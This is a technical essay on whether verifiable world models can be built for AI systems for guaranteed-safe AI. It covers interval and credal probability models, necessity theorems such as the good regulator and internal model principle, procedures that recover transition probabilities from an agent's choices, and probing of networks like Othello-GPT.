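Finding the maximum is easy for intervals. The checker sorts the next states from most to least dangerous and gives each one its lower probability limit. It then distributes the remaining probability in that order, raising each state to its upper limit before moving to the next, until none is left. Suppose a crossing ends in a collision with probability between 0.0001 and 0.0003, ends in a stall in mid-aisle with probability between 0.0005 and 0.01, and otherwise succeeds, with probability at least 0.99. The lower limits add up to 0.9906, which leaves 0.0094. The collision gets 0.0002 of this, which raises it to its upper limit of 0.0003. The stall gets the remaining 0.0092, which raises it to 0.0097, and success stays at 0.99.

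Intervals cannot express every kind of partial knowledge. An engineer may be sure that collisions are at most a tenth as common as stalls without knowing how common either is. A credal set, the kind of convex set that davidad's plan uses, can include this constraint. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) states the assumption behind such a set, that the true distribution lies somewhere in it. Convex means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set. Because an expected value changes linearly between two distributions, the checker can find the worst case at the set's corners. In a small example from *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (2026), a robot makes two moves, each of which succeeds with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9. Checking the four combinations of extremes is enough to show that the chance of both moves succeeding lies between 0.36 and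 0.81.

Neither format helps if the model's limits are wrong. With intervals, whoever extracts the model must also first settle which events can happen at all, a question that sampling cannot answer. Suilen and colleagues require each transition either to be absent or to have a lower limit above zero, because many standard algorithms depend on a fixed list of possible transitions (they note that statistical methods offer ways around this).

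Unknown probabilities can also be linked, which makes checking harder. A wet floor lengthens braking distances everywhere, so the probabilities in different parts of the warehouse rise and fall together. If the probabilities for each state and action vary independently of the others, and each set of possible values is convex, the checker can evaluate a policy in polynomial time, which usually keeps the work manageable as the model grows. Suilen and colleagues report that arbitrary links between states make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. The builder can ignore the links and let each value vary separately. This is sound because it only adds possibilities, but the verifier then has to guard against a floor that is always wettest wherever the robot is.

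### People in the model

Human behaviour is especially hard to put in a transition table. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both readable and highly accurate, and they point out that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest using a nondeterministic model instead, which lists the things a person might do without assigning probabilities, and the specification must hold for all of them. The model stays readable because it describes only the limits of human behaviour, not its causes.

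The more worker behaviour the model allows for, the more it restricts the robot. Suppose a robot drives at 2 metres per second and can brake to a halt in one second, over one metre. If workers in the model can move in any direction at up to 2 metres per second, a worker can cover 2 metres in that time, so the robot has to start braking whenever someone is within 3 metres. If the model also includes a worker who sprints at 7 metres per second, the distance grows to 8 metres, and in a busy warehouse the robot may hardly be able to move. Driving at half a metre per second would cut the distance to about 1.8 metres, but every delivery would take four times as long. No policy can rule out every contact, because a worker can always walk into a stationary robot, so the specification can forbid only collisions in which the robot is moving.

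People can recover useful policies by narrowing the list, for instance with a rule against running. Each restriction is an assumption about the world, so the certificate guarantees nothing if someone runs. The monitoring that Ammann proposes could detect a runner and trigger the brakes, though perhaps too late.

The same method does much worse for systems that talk to people. If the model allows readers to do anything with a piece of advice, almost no advice could be proved safe. Trained networks could help a great deal here, because they have been trained on vast amounts of data about how people behave. But a network's forecast that people rarely do something does not justify excluding that behavior from the model. Excluding it would require a proved bound, as with any other transition.

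### Size and audit

Finer models give less pessimistic answers, but the number of cells grows quickly. The simulated vehicle's three variables, with 60 intervals each, gave 216,000 cells. Ten variables at the same resolution would give about 600 quadrillion. One remedy is to start with a coarse grid and add detail only where the verifier reports an accident that the real system could not have. Peper and colleagues tried this on a standard test problem in which a car has to climb out of a valley. The model grew from 400 cells to about 6,500, and the share of good starting cells that they could verify rose from 8% to over 40%. This took more than an hour of computing. On the three-variable vehicle, the method brought no improvement.

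A model need not be a finite table. Ammann expects power grids and similar systems controlled by neural networks to be too large for the older techniques. Her programme is pursuing certificates such as Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that falls as the system runs, which shows that the system settles down without listing its states. An AI can do the hard work of finding such a function, and a small trusted program checks it. The checker still needs a description of how the system changes over time, so certificates ease the limit on size but leave the other five requirements in place.

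Nobody will read 216,000 rows either, but in the vehicle's case people can audit the rule that generated them, which consists of three short equations of motion, a steering rule and the choice of grid. An extracted table of similar size would need an equally short rule behind it, because otherwise auditors could only spot-check the rows and might easily miss an important one. Auditors also need to know where the model applies. Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to include its range of validity and its uncertainty, part by part, because an assumption may hold only some of the time. Delgrange would have the verifier mark the little-used shortcut as uncertified. He warns, however, that current estimates of a learned model's error tend to assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, and that assumption fails when a robot changes its policy.

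## Do capable systems have to contain a model of their environment?

Extraction can succeed only if the trained network contains the information that a verifier needs. Since 1970, researchers have proved several necessity theorems, which state that any system that performs well enough must contain, or at least determine, a model of its environment. The word "model" means something different in each theorem, and often much less than a transition function.

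### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, wanted to know whether the designer of a regulator, such as an airport control tower, needs a model of the system or merely finds one convenient. In their setting, the system is in some state S, with fixed probabilities, and the regulator takes an action R. Together these determine an outcome Z. The regulator succeeds if outcomes vary as little as possible, which means that their entropy,

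H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z),

is at its minimum. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping h: S → R, with one action for each state.

The proof starts from a regulator that, in some state, chooses at random between two actions with different outcomes. This regulator could shift probability towards whichever outcome is more common overall, or towards either one if they are equally common. The shift would make the distribution of outcomes more uneven and so lower its entropy, which means the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator's possible actions in a given state must therefore all lead to the same outcome, so it can drop all but one of them without changing the outcome.

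Suppose half of all days are cold, and a room stays at 20 degrees on warm days without heating. On cold days it stays at 20 if the heater runs and falls to 12 if it doesn't. A heater that runs on 90% of cold days keeps the room at 20 degrees 95% of the time, so the entropy of the room's temperature is about 0.29 bits. Running on every cold day reduces the entropy to zero. The resulting "model" has two entries, "cold: on" and "warm: off", so extracting it would recover only the heater's policy. It doesn't include how fast the room loses heat or what would happen if the heater ran on a warm day.

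In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth wrote that the title and summary of Conant and Ashby's paper might be the most misleading he had ever seen on a piece of mathematics. In the proof, the regulator can see the state directly, so a device that just outputs the state would count as a model of it. One commenter on the post added that a street cleaner who never works could be a "good regulator", because streets that are always full of rubbish have zero entropy. Another replied that Conant and Ashby had used "good" only to mean keeping outcomes regular, and had said so openly.

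Conant and Ashby also acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models even in their sense, though they called these "unnecessarily complex". This exception matters for trained networks because ordinary training does not guarantee the simplest network that can perform the task.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first let the regulator see only some data X about the state, and replaced low entropy with high expected utility as the goal. The output of the simplest optimal regulator then depends on X only through the posterior P(S | X), the probabilities of the possible states given the data. This is closer to what people mean by a model, but the regulator only has to produce the same outputs as one that calculates the posterior, and need not calculate it itself.

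His main result, which other people named the "Gooder Regulator" theorem, adds a second input, Y. The regulator sees X, stores a summary M, and then receives Y before it acts. Wentworth describes Y as determining which game the regulator has to play. He assumes that the regulator plays optimally and that M contains no more information than optimal play requires. He also assumes that the games are varied enough that, whenever two values of X lead to different posteriors, at least one game has a different best strategy under each. Under these assumptions, M must correspond one-to-one with the posterior P(S | X).

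For example, a robot receives a report on forklift traffic (X) at the start of a shift and can keep only a short note (M). Later it receives an order (Y) and picks a route. Suppose the report implies a 1%, 10% or 30% chance that a forklift is in the shortcut. If every order justifies a risk of up to 5%, the note needs only two possible values, one for "use the shortcut" and one for "avoid it". If some urgent orders justify a risk of up to 20%, the note needs a different value for each of the three cases. If the acceptable risk can be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the order, the exact probability has to be recoverable from the note.

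The proof has two halves. If two reports lead to the same posterior, the robot faces identical decisions after both, so distinguishing them in the note would store unnecessary information. If they lead to different posteriors, some order requires a different route after each, so using the same note for both would sometimes cause a mistake.

The system actually stores M, unlike Conant and Ashby's mapping, so there is something to extract. But the theorem doesn't specify how M is encoded. The robot's note could read "1%, 10%, 30%" or "blue, red, green", or it could be a scrambled string that only the robot's route planner can use. The note also describes only the state of the shortcut, not the effects of driving through it, unless S includes those effects.

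*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, the post behind the plan to keep a network's world model and discard the rest, applies the theorem to machine learning. X is the training data, M is the network's parameters and Y is the network's input when it runs. In Ruthenis's example, a network trained to drive can discard data about planes overhead, but it has to keep the connection between heavy clouds and rain, because rain affects visibility and handling. This is a persuasive argument that networks learn a good deal about the world, but it has gaps as a proof, because training rarely reaches the optimum and does not generally minimise the information stored. One commenter under Wentworth's post also noted that, with real training data, some differences in the world may not matter to any decision. Wentworth thought the theorem could apply to most network designs with careful setup, but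 he considered it more promising to ask when a regulator's model matches the structure of its environment, and not just the environment's input-output behaviour.

### The internal model principle

Control theory has a theorem of this kind, called the internal model principle. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published the classic version, for linear systems, in 1976. Wonham (2018) summarised the principle in two parts. If a controller works by feedback on its error and regulates perfectly, it contains an internal model, which is a copy of the equations that generate the disturbances. If regulation stays perfect under small changes in the system's parameters, the controller must have both error feedback and an internal model.

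Suppose a robot has to hold a fixed speed while a slope pulls it back with a constant force of 10 newtons. A proportional controller adds motor force equal to a gain k_p times the shortfall in speed. If the robot's friction coefficient is b, the shortfall settles at 10/(b + k_p). With b = 10 and k_p = 90, in matching units, the robot runs 0.1 metres per second too slow. The gap never closes, because with no shortfall the controller would add no force and the slope would slow the robot again.

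To remove the error, the controller has to keep supplying 10 newtons while its input is zero. An integrator can do this because it adds up past errors and holds the total once the error disappears. When its input is zero, its stored value θ obeys θ′ = 0, which is also the equation for a constant disturbance. *Regulation without calibration* (2025) describes this equation as an internal model that can generate any constant signal. A motor setting fixed in advance could also cancel the 10 newtons, but it would fail on any other slope.

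Engineers usually do the calculation with a variable s, where dividing by s stands for integrating over time. A constant disturbance of size d₀ becomes d₀/s. Chen (2015), in *Internal Model Principle and Repetitive Control*, takes a system 1/(ms + b) with mass m, and a controller k_p + k_i/s + k_d·s, where the middle term is the integrator. The error is

E(s) = −d₀ / ((m + k_d)s² + (k_p + b)s + k_i).

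The integrator has cancelled the s under d₀, and what remains dies away over time, so the error goes to zero.

The same argument works for a sine wave. Let the controlled system be N_P/D_P and the controller N_C/D_C, each a ratio of two polynomials in s. For a disturbance D(s), the error is

E(s) = −N_P·D_C / (D_P·D_C + N_P·N_C) × D(s).

The Laplace transform of a sine wave of frequency ω has s² + ω² in its denominator. If the feedback loop is stable, the other parts of the error die away, but an oscillation at frequency ω remains unless N_P·D_C cancels that factor. The controlled system might happen to block this frequency by itself, but a slight change in its parameters would undo the effect. A robust controller therefore needs s² + ω² in its own denominator, D_C.

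| Disturbance | Equation it obeys | Factor needed in the controller's denominator |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | d′ = 0 | s |
| Steady ramp | d″ = 0 | s² |
| Sine wave of frequency ω | d″ + ω²d = 0 | s² + ω² |

An engineer can use the table in reverse. Suppose a controller has the denominator s(s² + 100)(s + 3). The factor s cancels constant forces such as the pull of a slope. The factor s² + 100 cancels an oscillation at 10 radians per second, or one cycle every 0.63 seconds, which could come from a lopsided wheel. The factor s + 3 corresponds to a signal that dies away by itself, so it doesn't model any lasting disturbance.

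The right factor is necessary but not sufficient. In a worked example from Purdue University, a controller has to follow a steadily rising target. With one integrator, it settles 2 units behind. A controller made of two integrators has the required factor s², but it makes the loop unstable, so the error grows without limit.

### Why the linear case is easy

Extraction is simple here because the engineer knows the controller's mathematical form and the theorem specifies which factor to find. The engineer could also mix and rescale the controller's internal variables in any reversible way without changing the denominator or its factors.

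Even so, the extracted model describes the disturbances, not the robot. The integrator contains no information about the robot's mass or friction, and it removes the error whether the robot is light or loaded, as long as the loop stays stable. A verifier couldn't use it to work out how far the loaded robot travels after braking. The engineer may not learn much either, since extracting the disturbance equations may only recover what someone built into the controller. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (2026) treats prior knowledge of these equations as a standard assumption in this field, partly because they are hard to estimate from data.

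The principle also applies only when the error is exactly zero. Raising the proportional controller's gain from 90 to 9,990 cuts the shortfall from 0.1 to 0.001 metres per second without any integrator. Trained networks are never perfect, so good performance alone can't prove that they contain such a copy.

Much of the rest does not carry over to a large nonlinear network, which has no single denominator to factor. An engineer can approximate the network with a linear system near one operating point, but the factors may differ elsewhere. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes that the guarantees of nonlinear versions of the principle usually hold only within a limited range, and that an internal model is not always necessary. Eduardo Sontag, a control theorist, describes the principle in *Adaptation and regulation with signal detection implies internal model* as a "mold" for many possible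 theorems, each with its own technical conditions. Some condition is essential because a system whose output is always zero regulates perfectly without modeling anything. According to *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), the "model" in one abstract version is a map that a theorist defines between two systems, not a mechanism inside the controller.

### Recovering causes from decisions

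Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, drop the restriction to linear systems and look only at an agent's decisions. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a probabilistic model drawn as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. The agent makes one decision and receives utility. Its regret is how far its expected utility falls below the best achievable.

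They make the following assumptions:

- The agent's regret is at most δ under every "local intervention" on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to the others, for example by making the floor wet. The agent knows which intervention has happened but can't retrain.
- The best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
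- The decision does not affect any environment variable that influences the utility.
- The network of variables includes all their common causes.
- Whoever recovers the model knows what the variables are and how they determine the utility.

In almost all environments, an optimal agent's decisions determine all the causal links and probabilities among the variables that influence the utility. The exceptions are environments whose parameters happen to balance exactly. If the agent has a small regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and weak causal links may be missed. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret.

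The recovery method looks for the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a robot chooses between driving fast and driving slowly, and can't see whether the floor is wet or the grip is poor. Driving fast is worth 10 points if the grip is good and 0 if it is poor. Driving slowly is always worth 6. A questioner wants to know p, the probability of poor grip on a wet floor:

1. The questioner tells the robot that someone has made the floor wet. It drives slowly.
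2. The questioner tells it that someone has made the floor wet but has also ensured good grip. It drives fast.
3. The questioner tells it that the first case applies with probability q and the second with probability 1 − q, and raises q from zero until the robot switches from fast to slow.

At the switch, both speeds have the same expected utility, so 10(1 − qp) = 6, which gives p = 0.4/q. If the robot switches at q = 0.57, p is about 0.7. A similar series of questions might give a probability of 0.1 for poor grip on a dry floor. Wetting the floor therefore changes the grip, so the arrow runs from wetness to grip. If questions about the unaltered warehouse show that the grip is poor 22% of the time, the questioner can work out from the robot's choices of speed alone that the floor is wet 20% of the time, since 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.22.

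Regret makes the estimate of p less precise. If the robot may lose up to half a point of expected utility, it can switch anywhere between q = 0.50 and q = 0.64, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.80. Richens and Everitt measured this effect in 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden variables each, comparing the recovered graphs and probabilities with the true ones at different levels of regret.

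They conclude that people can always extract an interpretable causal model from a sufficiently capable and robust controller. This is the most useful result so far for guaranteed-safe AI, because the model has named variables and predicts the effects of interventions. But the questioner has to list and name the variables beforehand, so the model will leave out forklifts if nobody thinks of them. The model can also leave out small risks. A collision that carries a penalty of 100 points and has a probability of 0.0002 lowers expected utility by only 0.02 points, so an agent with a regret limit of 0.02 may act as if collisions never happened.

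The first assumption is very demanding as well. There are infinitely many mixtures of interventions, so people can test an agent on only a sample of them. The theorem also requires that the agent's decision can't affect the environment, so it excludes most robots and covers mainly tasks like classification and prediction. Richens and Everitt expected that they could relax this restriction, and Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) have since done so in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*. Their algorithm recovers causal knowledge from optimal policies of agents that change their surroundings, such as a robot that moves around a factory and transforms its products. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related theorem for agents that pursue goals over many steps.

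### Information with no fixed address

Richens and Everitt call an agent's policy "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone who has either one can calculate the other. Their theorem would also apply to a giant lookup table that lists the best decision for every intervention. The number 0.7 appears nowhere in such a table, so someone would have to calculate it from the entries where the decision switches. A network's knowledge might be spread out in the same way, so the theorem gives interpretability researchers no reason to expect a component that stores the causal graph.

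*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that an agent must keep some information in memory, even when it can't see the full state and is only good on average. Suppose a robot looks into an aisle whose far end it can't see. If a forklift has just driven in, the robot has a 90% chance of meeting it, and if one has just driven out, the chance is 10%. If the two cases are equally common, a robot that remembers which one happened can predict correctly 90% of the time, while a robot whose memory is the same after both will be right only half the time. Any robot that predicts clearly better than half the time must therefore store something that distinguishes the two cases.

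Agents that need to remember the same distinctions can store them differently. Nayebi shows that if two agents have almost no regret on the same tasks and remember no more than the tasks require, their memories match "up to invertible recoding". This means each memory can be translated into the other, but the translation may be extremely complicated, and the theorem doesn't provide it. Agents also don't have to remember distinctions that the tasks never test, however well they perform.

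An integrator in a controller appears as a factor in the denominator of the controller's transfer function, and it remains there under any reversible relabelling of the internal variables. None of these theorems identifies a comparable feature in a large network. The natural abstraction hypothesis would help if it were true, but it is a conjecture about real networks that doesn't follow from the theorems. Extracting the model therefore requires either querying the agent and calculating the model from its choices, or searching the network's internals for an encoding that may not be readable.

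## Can a world model be computed from an agent's choices?

Richens and Everitt showed how to recover causes by questioning an agent that makes a single decision. Richens and colleagues study agents that pursue goals over many steps, and prove that such an agent's choices are enough to determine the transition function, which is what a verifier needs. Their proof includes a procedure for calculating the probability of every transition, with a limit on the error, by setting the agent goals and seeing its first move, without looking inside the agent.

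### Goals, depth and failure rate

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions, where the agent sees the full state at every step and the transition probabilities never change. The agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, which rules out irreversible events. For example, a warehouse in which a collision ends the run doesn't qualify unless the model includes someone who resets the robot.

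Goals are written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events, and the proof needs only the operators "now", "next" and "eventually". For example, a cleaning robot's goal might be to eventually reach the kitchen and switch on the dishwasher in the next step. A goal can be a long sequence of such sub-goals, and the number of sub-goals is its depth n. A goal can also offer alternatives, as in the paper's example of a maintenance robot that may either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The better choice depends on how hard the repair is and how easy engineers are to find, so the robot's choice gives information about both.

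The agent's policy is deterministic, so the same goal and history always lead to the same action. For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must have a chance of success at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works or how anyone trained it.

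Let P be the true probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, and P̂ the estimate that the procedure returns. For any n above 1, Theorem 1 guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The limit shrinks as the goals get deeper. Even a poor agent can reveal a lot, since one with a failure rate of 0.9 needs goals only about ten times as deep as a perfect agent does to give the same limit.

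Theorem 2 covers myopic agents, which are good only at goals about the next state. Their choices give no information about any transition probability, even if the agents are optimal. To prove this, Richens and colleagues imagine a world where all actions have the same effect. Every choice is then optimal, so any pattern of choices is compatible with any transition probability between 0 and 1. Nayebi connects this result with the weakness of the good regulator theorem, noting that a fixed rule can be enough for immediate control but fails when a task requires coordination over many steps.

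### Finding where the agent changes its mind

Suppose we want to know how often a robot's gripper drops a wet parcel. The robot has to pick up a wet parcel ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals.

1. The questioner offers a choice: turn left and then have no drops in ten tries, or turn right and then have at least one.
2. If the robot turns right, the questioner raises the count. The choice is now between at most one drop and more than one, then between at most two and more than two, and so on.
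3. At the count k where the robot first turns left, the questioner stops and estimates the probability as (k − ½)/10.

If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most two drops is 38% and the chance of at most three is 65%. The best possible robot therefore first turns left at k = 3, which gives an estimate of 0.25. With 100 tries, it would switch at 30, and the estimate would be 0.295. The method works because the best possible robot switches at the median number of drops, which is never more than one away from the number of tries times P.

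A failure rate above zero makes the switching point less precise. With δ = 0.5 and ten tries, the robot may switch at two, three or four drops, so the estimate can be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.35.

The robot can answer without picking up any parcels, because the questioner needs only its first move. For a goal with 10,000 tries, the questioner can find the switch in about 14 questions by halving the range of counts each time. But each try adds two sub-goals, one for returning to the parcel and one for the outcome, so a goal with n tries has a depth of 2n + 1.

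### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of the procedure, which offers the agent a run of successes or a run of failures and varies the length of one of them. The test world had 20 states and 5 actions, with random transition probabilities and at most five possible outcomes per action. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, ten agents for each amount, and tested them on goals with maximum depths from 10 to 600.

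| Training steps | Mean error, depth 10 | Mean error, depth 100 | Mean error, depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every level of training and every depth, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1 and the theorem gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

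Most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times on average. An estimate of a one-in-five chance from 100 tries is typically off by about 0.03, which is almost exactly the error in the table. The questions therefore seem to have recovered nearly everything the agents had learned.

However, these agents were easy test cases. Each planned with an explicit learned model, so although the procedure used only the agent's choices, it was recovering a model that certainly existed. A network trained directly to act might choose less consistently. An average error of 0.031 is also more than 150 times the collision probability of 0.0002 in the earlier aisle-crossing example.

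### Certifying one transition at a time

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) doubt that a single failure rate can describe an agent's performance on all goals. They prove that no failure rate below 1 can hold at every depth for a suboptimal deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and the goal. The proof chains copies of a goal on which the agent does worse than the best agent. If the agent succeeds 95% as often as the best agent on one copy, it succeeds at most 36% as often on 20 copies in a row, and less than 1% as often on 100.

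This doesn't contradict Theorem 1, which requires the failure rate to hold only up to depth n. But a real agent's failure rate rises as goals get deeper, which makes it less likely that asking about ever deeper goals can reach any desired accuracy.

Lu and colleagues therefore make a separate guarantee for each transition. They use goals whose best achievable success depends on that one transition's probability and on nothing else in the environment. The agent chooses between making the transition happen exactly r times in n tries and exactly r + 1 times. If its failure rate on these goals is at most δ, and δ is below 0.5, then

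|P̂ − P| ≤ 1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

The first term falls as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so this limit is much tighter for a skilled agent and a moderate number of tries. The other term doesn't shrink with more tries, so the older limit eventually becomes tighter.

Before using the formula, someone has to establish that the agent has the required failure rate on these goals. Lu and colleagues' algorithm turns each of the agent's answers into an upper or lower limit on P, and certifies the transition if the true P lies within all of them. It therefore needs the true P, or a very good estimate of it, as an input. Anyone who has that number can write it straight into the world model and subtract it from the agent's implied estimate to get the exact error, so they have little need for the formula.

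Lu and colleagues answer that the algorithm is meant to audit an agent within a limited scope, not to reconstruct an unknown environment. In a simulator or a well-measured test site, it can show people where an agent's picture of the world is right. They can then limit its long plans to those areas, or train it more on the critical steps that fail. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent fetched a key and opened a door easily when its route ran mostly through certified transitions, but it walked into walls and went in loops when its route to a pen and paper ran through uncertified ones. Checking a sample of known transitions might also suggest how far to trust the agent's answers about unknown ones, but only if the unknown ones resemble the sample, and dangerous transitions may not, since they tend to be unusual.

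The filter is also strict. In a test on transitions with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, only 7.3% passed with δ = 0.01 and n = 100, and 3.2% passed with n = 400. Relaxing δ to 0.15 raised the share at n = 100 to about 40% but loosened the guarantee.

Lu and colleagues prove that, outside the certified transitions, one can construct a false model of the world in which an agent's bad performance on some set of goals counts as good. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether an agent is clumsy in the real world or skilled in an imaginary one. The warehouse robot that never saw a forklift in the shortcut, for example, makes choices that would all make sense in a warehouse without forklifts. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent is near-optimal only by the standards of its own world model, their procedure recovers that model, with the same limit on the error. A perfectly consistent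 set of answers may therefore still yield a mistaken model.

### Agents that randomise or see only part of the world

Frontier models usually pick their outputs with some randomness, and they see only a small part of the world they act in. Theorem 1 covers neither case. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), funded by ARIA, extends the theorem to both.

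For an agent that randomises, the questioner needs the probability of each first move, and looks for the count at which the agent begins to favour "at most k". The failure rate must be below 0.5. An agent that decides every such question by tossing a coin already achieves at least half the best possible success rate, and its answers contain no information. With n tries and L = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

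√( 2P(1 − P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n.

Cifuentes also proves that the same limit holds for an agent with only partial observations, even if all states look identical to it. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. An agent that wanders at random will eventually make all the required tries, so the only skill it needs is to pick the likelier alternative at the start. It may reach the goal without knowing that it has. Cifuentes notes that a penalty for taking too long might make the theorem false. If the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, even an optimal agent may know nothing about the underlying transitions.

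Agents learn from what they observe, so goals about observations are probably the more realistic case. Nayebi finds that, for such goals, different hidden dynamics can lead to the same behaviour on every goal of limited depth, so the agent's choices do not, in general, determine the transition function. People can still recover the agent's predictions of what it will observe after a given series of actions. A simple bet on an event shows only whether the agent thinks its probability is above or below one half. To estimate the probability itself, Nayebi lets the agent bet either on the event or on a lottery with a known chance λ of winning, and varies λ until the agent switches. For some repetitive tasks that can be reset, the agent's choices also yield a compact rule for updating the predictions after each step. The "states" of such a model are lists of predicted test results, which at least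 have a stated meaning.

Nayebi requires the agent to do well only on average, so the guarantee also applies only on average. With K evenly spaced lotteries and an average failure rate of δ̄, the mean squared error of the predictions is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²). If δ̄ is 0.01, a typical error could be as large as 0.14, so the result is not useful for predicting rare collisions.

### The depth needed for a rare collision

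In the earlier aisle-crossing example, the collision probability is 0.0002. Here the agent has a failure rate of 0.01, and the verifier needs an error of at most 0.0001, which was small enough for a proof about 100 crossings.

| Limit used | Crossings in each goal | Goal depth |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | about 20,200 | about 40,400 |
| Lu and colleagues | about 5,200 | about 10,400 |
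| Cifuentes, for an agent that randomises | about 53,500 | about 107,000 |

(Lu and colleagues' theorem calls its n the goal depth, which would make the depth about 5,200. In their proof, though, n counts the tries.)

A robot that crossed the aisle once a minute, nonstop, would need two weeks to make 20,200 crossings. The questioner sees only the robot's first move, but the guarantee assumes that the robot could complete the whole goal. Even a one-in-two-million chance of getting stuck for good after each crossing would by itself use up the permitted 1%.

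The limit in Theorem 1 is also no better than ordinary measurement. If someone watches n crossings and counts the collisions, the typical error of the observed frequency is √(P(1 − P)/n). Written in terms of tries, Theorem 1 gives the same expression divided by √(1 − δ). This is a guaranteed maximum rather than a typical error, but the guarantee depends on δ. To check the failure rate by experiment, people would have to watch the robot attempt the 20,200-crossing goal many times, yet they could estimate the collision probability about as accurately from a single attempt. Questioning the agent therefore makes sense mainly when people have other grounds for trusting its competence, such as long experience in warehouses whose records they don't have.

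With shallower goals, the collision can disappear from the model. Up to about 3,500 crossings, the robot can choose "no collisions at all" and stay within its failure rate, and the procedure then records a collision probability of zero. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that imperfect agents, or agents with limited goal depth, need not learn low-probability transitions. A careful verifier would replace the zero with the largest P that the limit still allows, which is about 0.002 for a goal depth of 1,001. At that rate, the risk of a collision over 100 crossings is about 18%, so the verifier would refuse the certificate.

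Lotteries could make the deep goals unnecessary. Suppose the agent's failure rate were at most 0.01 on each individual bet, including a bet between a collision on the next crossing and a lottery with a one-in-5,000 chance of winning. The lottery odds at which the agent switched its choice would then give the collision probability to within about 1% of its value. But a wrong choice in such a bet barely reduces the agent's chance of winning, because it would almost certainly lose either way. Ordinary training would hardly correct the mistake, and people would need very many trials to notice it.

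### What the verifier would receive

The procedure meets some of the verifier's requirements better than most ways of studying a network. The questioner defines the states, so each has a stated meaning. The goals require actions that the agent would normally avoid, so the model can cover those actions. Each transition has its own error bound, which people could convert into the intervals of an interval Markov decision process. Richens and colleagues point out that AI systems already make good predictions in domains that scientists can't model. They also point out that the extracted model should improve as agents get better at long tasks, which is when safety concerns are greatest.

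But as with Richens and Everitt's method, the model will leave out forklifts if the questioner doesn't think of them. The chance of a collision then changes with traffic that the model doesn't describe, so the theorem's assumption of fixed probabilities fails.

The number of questions is another obstacle. The simulated vehicle in the earlier example had 216,000 cells, or about 47 billion pairs of cells per action. Finding a switch among 20,200 tries takes 15 questions per pair, so each action would require about 700 billion questions. Someone who already knew which moves were physically possible could skip most of these questions, but that knowledge is part of what the extraction is supposed to produce.

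The result would also be a table of probabilities. Richens and colleagues note that it generally can't show which of two correlated variables causes the other, whereas an agent that adapts to changes in its environment, as in Richens and Everitt's theorem, must have learned this. Auditors who wanted a short rule that explained the probabilities would have to find it themselves.

To measure the collision probability for a safety model, the questioner has to offer the robot the goal of colliding more than k times. A robot with good safety training should refuse this goal and choose "at most k" for every k, starting with zero. The procedure would then conclude that collisions never happen, and it would do so most reliably for the robots that try hardest to avoid them. Nayebi's version avoids this problem because the agent's bet is only a report of which outcome it expects and has no effect on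 what happens. A language model can make such bets, but the guarantee would still require evidence that it bets well on events it has almost never seen.

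## What world models have been found inside trained networks?

Researchers can look for a world model inside the network instead of calculating one from an agent's choices. They have often found representations of the world's current state, but much less often the transition laws that describe how that state changes. Some networks perform their task almost perfectly even though researchers could not recover a coherent law from them.

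### Probes and the Othello board

The usual tool is a probe, a small model that predicts one variable from a network's activations, which are the numbers the network computes between input and output. Researchers run the network on many inputs, label each set of activations with the variable's true value, and train the probe on some of these examples. If the probe then predicts the variable correctly on the remaining examples, the activations contain information about it. A powerful probe might compute the variable on its own from traces of the input, so researchers prefer simple probes and compare their results with those from the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

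In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players flip their opponent's discs by trapping them between two of their own. The games were made up of random legal moves. The network, called Othello-GPT, received each game as a list of squares, with no information about the rules or even the existence of a board. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

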